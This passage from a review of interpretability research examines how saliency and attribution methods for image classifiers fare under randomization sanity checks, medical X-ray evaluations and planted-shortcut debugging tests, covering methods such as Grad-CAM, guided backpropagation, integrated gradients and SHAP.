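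Molnar recommends comparing several methods rather than using whichever ones passed the checks. He also wants "no more invention of new saliency methods" until researchers know better how to evaluate them. Examples in his chapter justify this caution. In one, the network classified a photograph of a dog beside a copy of the textbook as "greyhound", but Grad-CAM highlighted only the book.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a checklist for reporting attribution results, uses guided backpropagation as its example of a method that fails the sanity check. Manning's *Saliency mapping*, a textbook chapter, still teaches guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, but it also explains how to run sanity checks on them.

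Researchers did not stop using guided backpropagation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) in deep learning-based medical image analysis* (van der Velden, Kuijf and colleagues, 2021) lists it and the deconvnet among the most frequently used techniques in the field, though the survey also covers work from before 2018. *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023) covers only papers from 2020 onwards. One of these papers applied guided backpropagation to ultrasound images of knuckles and hearts, and several others used Grad-CAM. The software library iNNvestigate, which Molnar calls one of the most comprehensive, includes both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet.

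These examples show that people kept using methods that failed the randomization checks, but not how common those methods were before or after 2018. In a 2020 study, ophthalmologists and optometrists still rated one of them, guided backpropagation, highly as an explanation.

### Chest X-rays

*Assessing the Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2021) is the most thorough medical follow-up to the 2018 paper. Adebayo co-wrote both papers and helped develop the randomization code. The team judged eight attribution methods by four criteria: whether their maps located the abnormality, responded to the model's weights, stayed similar when the same network was retrained, and stayed similar when a different network design learned the same task.

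They used two public collections, one with 10,675 X-rays for pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall) and one with 14,863 for pneumonia. Both come with the location of each abnormality. For the randomization test, they trained Inception v3 on each collection and then applied cascading randomization down to the lowest layer. Unlike Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, they set a threshold for passing, which was the average SSIM of 50 randomly chosen pairs of maps made with the same method from the trained network. A method passed if its maps from the trained and the fully random network were less similar than this average.

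The preprint *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) gives the results for each method. The last column of the table shows whether maps from the trained network located pneumonia better than maps from the random one.

| Method | Verdict in 2018 | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia | Locating pneumonia, trained against random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
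| Plain gradient | passed | failed | passed | better |
| Grad-CAM | passed | passed | passed | better |
| Guided backpropagation | failed | passed | passed | no clear difference |
| Guided Grad-CAM | failed | passed | passed | better |
| SmoothGrad | none | failed | passed | worse |
| Integrated gradients | none | failed | failed | no clear difference |
| Integrated gradients with SmoothGrad | none | failed | passed | worse |
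| XRAI | not tested | failed | failed | better |

Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed in 2018, pass on both collections, but this does not overturn the earlier result. Arun and colleagues compared the maps only after randomizing every layer. Guided backpropagation does respond to the lower layers, as the 2020 erratum acknowledged, so this test cannot detect its insensitivity to the upper layers. The two methods may also have passed partly because chest X-rays look much alike. A method that partly redraws its input will therefore produce similar maps for different patients, which makes the threshold easier to meet.

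The plain gradient's result depended on the measure as well as the data. In an earlier short paper, *Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020), most of the same team tested it on the pneumonia X-rays using rank correlation and the overlap between the map and the marked area. Its maps barely degraded when the team randomized the weights or the labels, and only Grad-CAM's changed substantially. With SSIM and the new threshold, the plain gradient passed when tested on the same collection.

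XRAI, a 2019 method that builds on integrated gradients and highlights whole regions, was the best saliency method at finding abnormalities. Arun and colleagues measured this with the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 if a map ranks every marked pixel above all the others. XRAI scored 0.519 for pneumonia and 0.224 for pneumothorax, while networks trained to locate the abnormality scored 0.596 and 0.404. A single average of all the marked areas, used for every patient, scored 0.465 and 0.142, and XRAI was the only saliency method that did significantly better than this average.

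XRAI also gave the most similar maps for two separately trained copies of the same network. Arun and colleagues counted this as a strength, but it may have the same cause as XRAI's failure on the randomization test. A map that mostly follows the outlines of the X-ray will stay similar whether the network is retrained or its weights are randomized.

None of the eight methods met all four criteria. The published paper says that saliency maps in medical imaging call for "additional scrutiny" and recommends detection or segmentation models for locating abnormalities. Its advice against using saliency maps for this purpose applies to Grad-CAM as much as to guided backpropagation.

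Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'* that a team led by Pranav Rajpurkar separately compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten common findings in chest X-rays. All seven did consistently worse than the radiologists.

Some later work is suitably modest about what the maps can do. *Development and validation of a deep learning model*, a study of tuberculosis screening for immigrants and refugees bound for the United States, used Grad-CAM and XRAI on a small selection of X-rays. The paper describes this step as "primarily exploratory" because nobody had marked the abnormalities on these images. It used XRAI even though the method had failed the randomization test on both of Arun and colleagues' collections.

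### Integrated gradients stays in dispute

In Arun and colleagues' study, integrated gradients failed on both collections and located pneumonia no better with trained weights than with random ones. Sundararajan and Taly's objection still applies to these results, because with a black baseline the X-ray itself is present in the maps from both sets of weights, and the shared outlines raise their SSIM score. Pneumonia also usually appears pale, so even a map that only favours bright pixels may find some of it. Trained weights did improve localization on the pneumothorax images, where the abnormality is dark.

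Other tests have given mixed results for integrated gradients. Sixt and colleagues concluded that the method avoids the convergence problem because it averages true gradients. They also cited a test by Hooker and colleagues, who removed the highest-scoring pixels from the images and retrained the network on what was left. Integrated gradients did as badly as guided backpropagation in that test, and both did worse than a random choice of pixels.

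### Grad-CAM and the meaning of a pass

Grad-CAM has the best record in these tests, and some researchers treat passing them as proof that a method is valid. *Automatic Childhood Pneumonia Diagnosis Based on Multi-Model Feature Fusion* applied cascading randomization to three networks, found that the Grad-CAM maps became less similar to the originals, and concluded that the heatmaps give "reliable and model-dependent insights". *XRelevanceCAM* presented a related method for microscope images of tissue, reported that its maps deteriorated under randomization, and stated that, according to Adebayo and colleagues, this makes it "a valid explanation method".

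The 2018 paper does not support that inference, because Adebayo and colleagues offered the test only as a way to reject methods. It is fair to call the pneumonia result "model-dependent", but the result is not enough to justify "reliable".

Passing the test is especially weak evidence for Grad-CAM, because the method can hardly fail the first step of the cascade, where randomizing the output layer changes the gradient it relies on. The test does not check whether the weighted sum describes the decision correctly, or whether a cell in the coarse grid corresponds to the part of the photograph beneath it. *When Explanations Lie* also cites work by Viering and colleagues, who could alter Grad-CAM's explanations arbitrarily by slightly changing the network's architecture.

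Grad-CAM is popular for reasons other than having passed the randomization checks. It works with any convolutional network, as van der Velden and colleagues note, while its predecessor, class activation mapping, needs a particular kind of final layer. Unlike guided backpropagation, it distinguishes between classes, and its smooth heatmaps are easy to lay over an X-ray. *Metaheuristic-Optimized Convolutional Neural Network for Automated Diagnosis of Viral Pneumonia and Tuberculosis* calls Grad-CAM and its extension Grad-CAM++ "standard mechanisms for validating model focus". As evidence, it cites earlier studies that obtained coherent maps highlighting diseased regions of the lung, so it relies on the older test of whether maps look plausible rather than on the randomization checks.

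Grad-CAM passed the randomization checks on convolutional networks, but many researchers now use it on vision transformers. These models cut the image into patches, turn each patch into a list of numbers called a token, and combine information across tokens at every layer. They have no convolutional feature maps, so researchers have to choose what Grad-CAM will use instead.

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers*, counted well over 100 plausible versions of Grad-CAM for a single standard transformer. On one photograph of a terrier, some versions highlighted the dog, others highlighted its surroundings, and some maps from the final layer were nearly blank. A researcher could pick the most convincing map, deliberately or not, and still report only that the study "used Grad-CAM".

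Wall and colleagues then read 175 papers that applied Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers. Of these, 101 (58 percent) cited only methods designed for convolutional networks. Another 17 cited only a software library, and 13 cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM. Only 26 justified their version or explicitly relied on earlier work that had adapted the method to transformers. A randomization result for Grad-CAM on Inception v3 is not evidence about most of these versions, and a reader cannot repeat the test without knowing which version produced a heatmap.

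## Randomization checks in new-method papers and peer review from 2019

After 2018, some researchers began to advertise that their attribution methods passed the randomization checks. In 2021, Jalwana and colleagues put "sanity preserving" in the title of their paper on CAMERAS, a relative of Grad-CAM. Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues (2026) still describe CAMERAS that way in *What Pixels Are Enough?*. Other papers on new attribution methods include a short section or appendix reporting that the method passes "the sanity check". Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, warned that parameter randomization was "often overestimated and regarded as a sole criterion" for choosing explanation methods.

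The check varies widely between papers. Researchers have randomized the last layer, the last three layers, ten layers chosen at random, or the whole network. Some used several similarity measures to compare the maps, and others showed the maps for one photograph.

### Reviewers in 2019 and 2020

A randomization check seems to have helped *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (2019) get into NeurIPS. In the meta-review, a short summary of the decision, the conference wrote that the authors' response "on adding sanity check and others" had increased its confidence in the paper.

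The paper proposes a measure called infidelity, which tests how well a saliency map $E(x)$ predicts the effect of changing the input:

$$\mathrm{INFD}(E,f,x)=\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^\top E(x)-(f(x)-f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random perturbation subtracted from the image $x$, and $f$ is the model's output. If the infidelity is zero, the map predicts every change in the output exactly. The paper also derives the map with the lowest infidelity for a given kind of perturbation.

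The sanity check in the meta-review probably referred, at least in part, to something other than a randomization test. In the published reviews (NeurIPS, 2019), the reviewer had asked the authors to try more kinds of perturbation to verify their claims about which maps are optimal. After reading the response, the reviewer thanked them for "additional 'sanity check' experiments". The published paper contains two experiments with that name. One is close to what the reviewer had requested. It confirms the authors' proposition that SHAP, a method that borrows from game theory, has the lowest infidelity for the perturbations on which SHAP is based. The other is the parameter randomization test, but it is unclear from the reviews whether the authors added it at the same stage.

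For that test, they randomized only the last layer of ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and computed the average rank correlation between the maps before and after. With signs kept, the correlation was between 0.10 and 0.18 for all five methods. With absolute values, it was between 0.57 and 0.62 for the plain gradient, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both, and 0.28 for the new method. They reported both sets of numbers and concluded that every method passes if the signs are kept. The result therefore still depended on the choice that Sundararajan and Taly had criticised a year earlier.

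Reviewers of FullGrad at NeurIPS 2019 wanted different evidence. FullGrad adds the contributions of a network's bias terms to those of the input. In the response NeurIPS published, the FullGrad team reported a digit-flipping test that one reviewer had suggested, which involves removing pixels to turn an 8 into a 3. They also defended their pixel-removal test against another reviewer's doubts. The response does not mention random weights, though the team apologised for not having room to answer every question.

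Their results show how much processing a map can affect the verdict on it. In the digit-flipping test, the raw FullGrad map shifted the odds towards "3" by 12.93 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 8.48 for the processed map, though both figures varied widely between images. The processed map did better when the team removed the 70 percent of pixels with the lowest scores, which should barely affect the output: it changed by 0.08, compared with 0.35 for the raw map. The team's explanation was that digit flipping depends on the signs of the scores, while pixel removal depends only on their size.

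By 2020, at least one NeurIPS reviewer had used the randomization results to argue against a design choice. The paper under review proposed a way to compress a network while preserving its saliency maps. It weighted the network's channels with Grad-CAM and set negative weights to zero. In the published reviews, the reviewer objected that discarding negative values had made other methods "prone to failing sanity checks", and cited *When Explanations Lie*.

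The objection stretches that study's findings. Sixt and colleagues had traced the failure to discarding negative values at layer after layer, whereas the compression paper did so once, after the backward pass. Grad-CAM also sets negative values to zero in its last step, and it still passes the randomization checks. The reviewer called this a "small concern" and worried more that the compressed network might learn to copy the original's saliency maps without copying how it reaches its decisions. To test for that, the reviewer suggested removing pixels rather than randomization. The reviewer later raised the score because the authors had answered the main concerns.

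These reviews show that some reviewers knew the randomization results and expected authors to take them into account, but not that NeurIPS required the test. None of the reviewers quoted here cited a rule. The 2026 checklist *Local Additive Feature Attribution* is stricter, since a method must pass both the parameter and the label test to count as an explanation. It also warns that a method can pass both and still be useless. But the checklist is a proposal to other researchers, not the policy of a conference or journal.

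### Checks judged by eye

*Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) introduced h-Shap, which is based on Shapley values. The Shapley value of a part of an image is the average change in the model's output when that part is added to every possible combination of the other parts. There are too many combinations to compute this for thousands of pixels, so h-Shap divides the image into quadrants, computes their Shapley values, and subdivides only the quadrants that matter.

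In an appendix, the h-Shap paper applies the parameter randomization test to h-Shap and the five methods it is compared with, including Grad-CAM. The test randomizes all the weights at once in a small network trained to detect crosses among coloured shapes. The paper shows some example maps without measuring their similarity, and concludes that every method passes because "the saliency maps degrade completely with a random model".

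Randomizing all of a network's weights at once is a weak version of the test. It cannot detect that a method ignores only the upper layers, which is how guided backpropagation passed on chest X-rays. h-Shap was also unlikely to fail, because it works entirely from the network's outputs, and a network with random weights would not be expected to respond to crosses. Teneggi and colleagues did not repeat the check on their two realistic tasks, finding malaria parasites in blood smears and green traffic lights in street scenes.

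The experiment with crosses gave much better evidence than the randomization check. Because a cross alone determined the label and the network was more than 99 percent accurate, Teneggi and colleagues could compare each map with the true positions of the crosses, and they reported numerical scores for 600 images.

Xuan, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *SUNY*, used the stronger cascading version of the test but applied it to only one photograph. SUNY produces two heatmaps, one showing the regions necessary for a prediction and the other showing the regions sufficient for it. They randomized VGG-16 layer by layer from the top, printed the maps in a row, saw significant changes, and wrote that their explanations "pass the sanity check".

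The SUNY paper's other tests used every correctly classified image from two collections, one of 50,000 images and one of 5,794, so it would have been easy to calculate a rank correlation over a few hundred images for the randomization check. The paper also cites the check as part of its evidence that SUNY is "more faithful", which suggests a comparison. But the figure shows only SUNY's maps, so readers cannot tell whether Grad-CAM's maps would have changed more or less.

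Readers who are shown a row of heatmaps from one photograph must again judge by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had criticised, although they now look for change instead of a well-outlined object. Almost any map changes a little when the weights change, and without a number or a comparison readers can't decide how much change is enough.

### A scorecard for object detectors

Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried to make visual judgement more systematic in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*. An object detector draws a box around each object it finds and names its class, so a saliency map can explain either the class or one edge of the box. They tested guided backpropagation, integrated gradients and the SmoothGrad versions of both on three detectors, twelve combinations in all, and did not propose a new attribution method.

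They randomized each detector in stages, starting with the last layers, and computed the average SSIM over 15 images. They also scored the maps from the fully random detectors by eye on six criteria. A map lost a point if it looked like the output of an edge detector, highlighted only the object in question, or contained artifacts such as a checkerboard pattern. It gained a point if it highlighted more than one object, changed in texture, or had a different range of values from the original map. For each criterion, the opposite finding received the opposite score.

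A combination that scored well on any of the six criteria received one extra point, and Padmanabhan and colleagues counted this as passing. This standard is very low, because a different range of values would be enough to meet it, even though the usual rescaling of heatmaps hides this difference from the viewer.

Integrated gradients, guided backpropagation and the SmoothGrad versions of both scored the maximum of 7 on EfficientDet-D0, the newest of the detectors, and 5 on SSD, an older one. On Faster R-CNN, both versions of integrated gradients scored 5, while both versions of guided backpropagation scored 1. Padmanabhan and colleagues concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the attribution method.

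Part of this may have a simpler explanation. According to their paper, EfficientDet-D0 has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation on this detector reduces to the plain gradient, which had passed in 2018. Guided backpropagation's score of 7 is therefore not evidence in favour of the method itself.

The paper also contradicts itself. Padmanabhan and colleagues write that "all the explanation methods pass the model randomization test", but in several captions they note that Faster R-CNN fails it. They conclude that only EfficientDet-D0 produces explanations that pass both the parameter and the label test, but they ran the label test only on a version of SSD trained to find marine debris. They trained a second copy on random class labels and distorted boxes, compared the two copies' maps by eye, and found that none of the methods failed.

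Part of the confusion comes from the checkerboard pattern that appeared in the Faster R-CNN maps after randomization. Padmanabhan and colleagues attributed the high SSIM scores of guided backpropagation to this pattern, even though the pattern's centre moved across the image. They acknowledged that their image set was small, explaining that computing a map for every detection, box edge and level of randomization takes a long time.

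### Numbers can mislead too

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie (2025), in *Disentangling Visual Transformers*, did measure similarity. Their model, HiT, is a vision transformer that keeps the information from each image patch separate, so that the class score is a sum of contributions from the patches. If $h_v$ is what patch $v$ contributes over all layers and $w_c$ holds the final classifier's weights for class $c$, then, apart from a constant,

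$$S_c(x)=\sum_v w_c^\top h_v,\qquad E_v=w_c^\top h_v$$

where $E_v$ is the patch's score in the saliency map.

They applied cascading randomization and compared the maps using absolute rank correlation and absolute Pearson correlation, which compares the scores themselves instead of their order. Both correlations fell below 0.5 after they randomized the classifier, then levelled off. The drop is expected because the first step replaces $w_c$, and the map consists of products with $w_c$.

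Sundararajan and Taly had objected to ignoring the signs, but doing so makes this test harder to pass. Sign changes alone cannot cause a low correlation when signs are ignored, so a low correlation is better evidence that the map has changed.

Jeanneret and colleagues took the low similarity to suggest that the highlighted regions are "indeed what the model sees". The test cannot show this, because it can only rule methods out. HiT's design supports the claim much better, because the scores in the map are the terms the model adds up to make its prediction.

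Two papers from 2026 show that the choice of similarity measure can reverse the result of a randomization check, in opposite directions. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) reports that one of its own methods, SplitLRP, failed the check. The test replaced the weights in the last three fully connected layers of VGG-16 with Gaussian noise and compared the maps from before and after using three measures. The signed rank correlation was about 1.00 and the HOG similarity about 0.99, so the map hardly depended on the layers that turn visual patterns into a class. But SSIM was only about 0.45 to 0.56.

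A paper that reported only SSIM could have presented this result as a pass. The gap may arise because SSIM also compares brightness and contrast. If randomization multiplied every score in the map by the same positive number, SSIM could fall while the pixel ranking and edge directions stayed the same.

The opposite happened in *qZACH-ViT* (2026), which presents a vision transformer that produces its own saliency map. After full randomization, the cosine similarity between the old and new maps was still 0.963, where 1 means that they are identical up to scale. But the rank correlation between the patches had become negative, and the top 10 percent of patches in the two maps overlapped by 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. So the map no longer highlighted the same places, despite the high cosine similarity.

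The cause is that the map is smooth and has no negative values. For two large maps whose scores are unrelated but have the same mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the cosine similarity is about

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\mu^2+\sigma^2}$$

If the scores typically vary by 20 percent around their mean, the cosine similarity of two such maps is 0.96, so they will look nearly identical whatever they highlight. *qZACH-ViT* also found a cosine similarity close to 1 for RISE, which covers an image with random masks and records how the model's output changes. Like h-Shap, RISE uses only the model's outputs, and its ranking of the patches also deteriorated.

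### Which part of the model, and which input

The choice of layers to randomize matters as much as the measure. Randomizing only the last few layers, as *Hidden Monotonicity* did, is a good way to catch methods that ignore how the network chooses between classes. Cascading randomization can reveal the same failure if the researcher reports the early steps.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) compares existing methods on models of different sizes. Its randomization check reinitializes ten randomly selected layers, so the result depends partly on which layers are selected. A map could change only because the selection included lower layers, and even guided backpropagation responds to those. The check used 32 photographs of pets for each random seed. The paper used pet photographs because the methods had scored best on them, reasoning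 that a method that fails there would probably fail on harder data too. This is a sensible way to look for failures, but passing on the easiest data is weak evidence that a method would pass on harder data.

The same paper pairs this check with a test that shuffles the pixels of the input image, which a method passes if its explanation changes. Despite the similar name, this input randomization test is very different from the label randomization test of 2018. A method that just copies the image into the map would pass, since a shuffled image gives a shuffled copy. The test can detect a map that ignores the input, but not one that follows the input too closely, which was the problem with guided backpropagation.

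*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) moves the comparison away from the heatmap. It describes attribution as a game in which players move from the output back to the input, and each possible route through the network has a certain probability. The saliency map adds up the routes that end at each pixel. Two networks can then be compared by the Hellinger distance between their route probabilities $P$ and $Q$:

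$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{1-\sum_{\zeta}\sqrt{P(\zeta)\,Q(\zeta)}}$$

The sum runs over all routes $\zeta$. The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no route in common. Suppose a trained network always reaches a certain pixel through one neuron and a random network always reaches it through another. Their saliency maps can be identical even though the distance is 1.

Under cascading randomization, this distance separated trained from randomized networks even where their saliency maps stayed similar. A method can therefore respond to changes in the weights along individual routes but lose those differences when it adds the routes up. The distance helps researchers compare what two networks compute, but someone who sees only the saliency map still cannot tell the trained network from the random one.

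## From random weights to deliberately planted faults, 2019 to 2022

Passing the parameter randomization test requires little of an attribution method. A network with random weights has lost everything it learned, and its wrong answers make that clear without a heatmap. Harmful faults are usually much smaller. In 2019, for example, Badgeley and colleagues found that a network trained to detect hip fractures relied on the type of scanner. Such a network may do well on test images, and much of what it has learned may be sound. Its saliency maps could change completely when the weights are randomized, yet fail to show that the network relies on the scanner.

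Sensitivity to randomization is therefore different from the ability to detect a particular fault. To detect a fault, a method must highlight the feature that the faulty network wrongly relies on, and must not highlight that feature for a healthy network that ignores it.

From 2019, several teams directly tested whether explanations could reveal a known fault. They altered the training data or the network, confirmed that the alteration changed the network's behavior as intended, and then checked whether the explanations revealed it. The confirmation is necessary because a network trained on data that contains a shortcut may not learn to use it.

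### Objects pasted onto scenes

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted cut-out objects such as dogs and backpacks onto photographs of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields. Their dataset, BAM, has 10 object classes, 10 scene classes and 1,000 images of every combination. They trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene, using the same images. When they removed the objects, the object network's accuracy fell from 91.1 to 9.7 percent, no better than guessing, while the scene network's rose slightly, from 94.0 to 95.5 percent.

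Nobody knows exactly how much a dog should count in either network, but it should count for more in the object network. Yang and Kim therefore compared the average score $G$ that a method gives to the object's pixels in the two networks:

$$\mathrm{MCS}=G(f_{\mathrm{object}})-G(f_{\mathrm{scene}})$$

Among the saliency methods, Grad-CAM showed the largest contrast. Only TCAV did better. It measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user defines with example images. The plain gradient, which had passed the 2018 tests, showed little contrast.

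Yang and Kim also varied how informative a dog was. They trained ten scene networks, from one in which dogs appeared only in bamboo forests to one in which dogs appeared in every scene. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog fell as the dog became less informative. The maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, and the dog's edges remained visible.

The plain gradient did much better when Yang and Kim looked for false alarms. They adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until adding it had almost no effect on the network's output, although it still looked like a dog. In more than 80 percent of images, most methods gave this dog much higher scores than the patch of scene it covered. Grad-CAM and the plain gradient were the exceptions. A user who wants to avoid false alarms might therefore choose the plain gradient, though Grad-CAM would be better for comparing two networks.

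### Birds on sky, dogs on bamboo

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* compares 15 attribution methods on four kinds of bug. One of the bugs, a misleading background, is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

The team placed every bird in the training images in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small convolutional network to distinguish birds from dogs. To confirm that the network relied on the backgrounds, they tested it on skies and bamboo forests with no animals. It classified the skies as birds and the forests as dogs 97 percent of the time.

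If the network uses only the background, a faithful map of a dog in front of bamboo should be bright everywhere except for a dark area in the shape of the dog. The team compared the real maps with two versions of this ideal. The first mask, $M_1$, is 1 on the background and 0 on the animal. The second starts from the method's own map of the empty background and blacks out the area where the animal would be:

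$$M_2=M_1\odot E(x_{\mathrm{background}})$$

The table gives the average similarity (SSIM) over 190 images for six of the methods. VarGrad works like SmoothGrad but takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their average. LIME hides parts of the image and fits a simple model to the network's responses.

| Method | Uniform background mask | Mask from the method's own map |
|---|---|---|
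| Plain gradient | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| SmoothGrad, squared | 0.06 | 0.89 |
| VarGrad | 0.08 | 0.98 |

The paper concludes that the methods identify the misleading background. The scores in the last column are weak evidence for this, because each method is compared with its own output. A method that traces the outline of every bamboo stem, whatever the network does, would also score well. VarGrad ranks first in that column and almost last in the other, possibly because its maps are mostly dark, and two mostly dark maps have a high SSIM.

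The correct map is also in some doubt. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) checked a network trained on the same data and found that it could classify accurately from either the background or the animal alone, so a map that highlights the dog might be faithful. They also pointed out that an area cut out in the shape of a dog still shows that the animal is a dog, so a network could use the outline even if it ignored everything inside.

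### Making the shortcut unavoidable

To remove this doubt, Zhou and colleagues made the rest of the image useless. They took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels, keeping each with probability $r$ and flipping it otherwise. They then altered only the images with a positive new label, for example by adding a watermark. A network that ignores the watermark has an expected accuracy of at most

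$$p^*=\max(r,\,1-r)$$

With $r=0.5$, this is 50 percent. The chance of getting at least 95 percent of 200 test images right by luck is then less than 1 in $10^{43}$, so a network that does so must be using the watermark. The correct map puts all its scores $s_i$ inside the region $F$ where the alteration can appear:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(F)=\frac{\sum_{i\in F}|s_i|}{\sum_i|s_i|}\approx 1$$

The region is the same for images without the watermark, because a network can also decide by noticing that the watermark is missing.

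Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration: watermarks, blurring, dimming, colour shifts and noise. Of these networks, 70 percent exceeded 95 percent accuracy. None of the five attribution methods they tested consistently placed nearly all of its scores inside the altered region. SHAP did best, placing 69 percent there on average, but the region covered an average of 40 percent of the image, so a random map would have scored about 40 percent. SHAP also detected large watermarks better than small ones, although people need the most help with artifacts they can hardly see. Most methods did worse when a watermark was absent than when it was present.

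The same design works for text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every "a", "an" and "the" to "the" in reviews labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. The networks reached more than 97 percent accuracy, which was possible only by using these articles. Attention weights set how much each word contributes to a network's summary of the text, and researchers often treat them as a measure of importance. On average over 11 training runs, the articles received only 10.3 percent of the attention, while making up 7.9 percent of the words.

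Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" before anyone relies on an explanation method. The developer trains a network that is guaranteed to use a known feature, then checks whether the method highlights that feature.

### When the answer depends on several objects

A network may also combine several parts of an image, which was much harder for the methods to show. Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021), in *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, drew small black images containing up to three white objects: a letter A or B, a large box and a small box. They trained networks to follow seven rules. Under a simple rule, the network answers 1 if the large box is present. Under one of the complex rules, its answer depends on the large box if the small box is present, and on the letter otherwise. They tested every combination of objects to confirm that the networks followed the rules.

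The rule determines the correct map for each image. In the complex example, if both boxes are present, the map should show them as bright and the letter as dark. Kim and colleagues counted a map as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects.

Most methods met this standard on average for the simple rules, but the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation did not. Every method did worse on the complex rules. Only an LRP variant succeeded on every kind of image that also contained an irrelevant object, and it did so for only one rule. Integrated gradients, one of the best methods overall, highlighted nearly every object regardless of the rule, so a user could not have worked out the rule from its maps.

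The black background probably favours some methods. Integrated gradients with a black baseline can give scores only to the white objects. With the plain gradient, a black pixel may correctly have a nonzero score, since a new box drawn there could change the answer. But when the team replaced the black background with photographs of baseball stadiums, all the methods did worse. Even on the simple rules, their worst-case results fell far below the threshold.

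Kim and colleagues noted that even methods that pass the 2018 tests fail here. The plain gradient did poorly even on simple rules. Grad-CAM did reasonably well on those but much worse on complex ones.

### What users relied on

Even an accurate saliency map is only useful for debugging if people act on it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* reports a study in which 54 people played quality testers at a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs with each classifier's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

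Participants firmly rejected a network with a random top layer, one trained on random labels, and one that was shown breeds it had never learned. But they mostly gave the wrong breed names as their reason, and rarely the maps. The network that relied on backgrounds was a better test of the maps, because the test photographs had the same backgrounds, so its answers would mostly have been right. With plain gradient maps, the average rating was 3.88 for the healthy network and 2.35 for this one. With SmoothGrad, the ratings were 3.77 and 1.98. With integrated gradients, the faulty network scored slightly higher, at 3.05 against 2.81.

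The maps therefore influenced some people, though not enough for them to reject the network as clearly as the others. The team cautioned that people may rely on predictions less when they cannot judge the answers themselves. Most people, for example, cannot tell when an X-ray has been wrongly graded, though they can recognise a wrongly labelled pug.

Two other bugs were hard to detect from the maps. When the team flipped 10 percent of the training labels, the maps of mislabelled images looked much the same as maps from a network trained with the correct labels, with SSIM scores from 0.73 to 0.99. The team also gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on handwritten digits. The plain gradient maps had an SSIM of 0.70 with those from a network trained on clothing, so a viewer could mistake one for the other. But their rank correlation was almost zero, which means the two maps ranked the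 pixels in unrelated orders.

### Faults the user does not suspect

In most of these experiments, the researchers knew what to look for and chose images that contained it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested what happens when the user does not know what to look for. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of one age group and trained a network to estimate bone age. In other versions they used a striped pattern or a blurred background, and they repeated the experiments with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

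They called a network faulty if adding the signal to images from other classes changed its prediction to the tagged class more than 85 percent of the time, and healthy if this happened at most 10 percent of the time. The correct map for a faulty network highlights only the tag. The table shows SSIM scores for the hand X-rays.

| Method | Faulty network, tagged image, compared with the correct map | Healthy network, tagged image, compared with the same map | Faulty compared with healthy network, untagged image |
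|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Guided backpropagation, which had failed the randomization checks in 2018, highlighted the tag more strongly than any other method, but it did so even for the healthy network, which ignored the tag. The other methods also highlighted the tag for the healthy network. For the dog photographs, the plain gradient scored higher for the healthy network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore poor evidence that a network uses the tag, unless the user can compare the map with one from a network that ignores it.

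The last column covers a user who has only untagged images. A high score means that the faulty network's maps look normal. Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the methods would not alert this user to the fault. Guided backpropagation's score of 0.75 clearly supports that conclusion. By the paper's rule of thumb, the other three scores indicate only weak similarity, so those maps did differ. Users would still find it hard to make use of the difference, because they normally have no healthy network for comparison, and two healthy networks trained separately may also produce different maps. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even to someone looking for it.

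A study with 200 participants gave a similar result. Different groups saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction, while a control group saw only predictions. Participants who had not been told about possible shortcuts gave the faulty network a median rating of 3 out of 5 with each kind of explanation and 4 without any. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected the network, with a median of 2. TCAV requires the user to name the suspected concept in advance, so it can confirm a suspected shortcut but is less likely to reveal an unexpected one. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, argues that some explanations may detect unknown spurious correlations.

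### Comparing a suspect network with healthy ones

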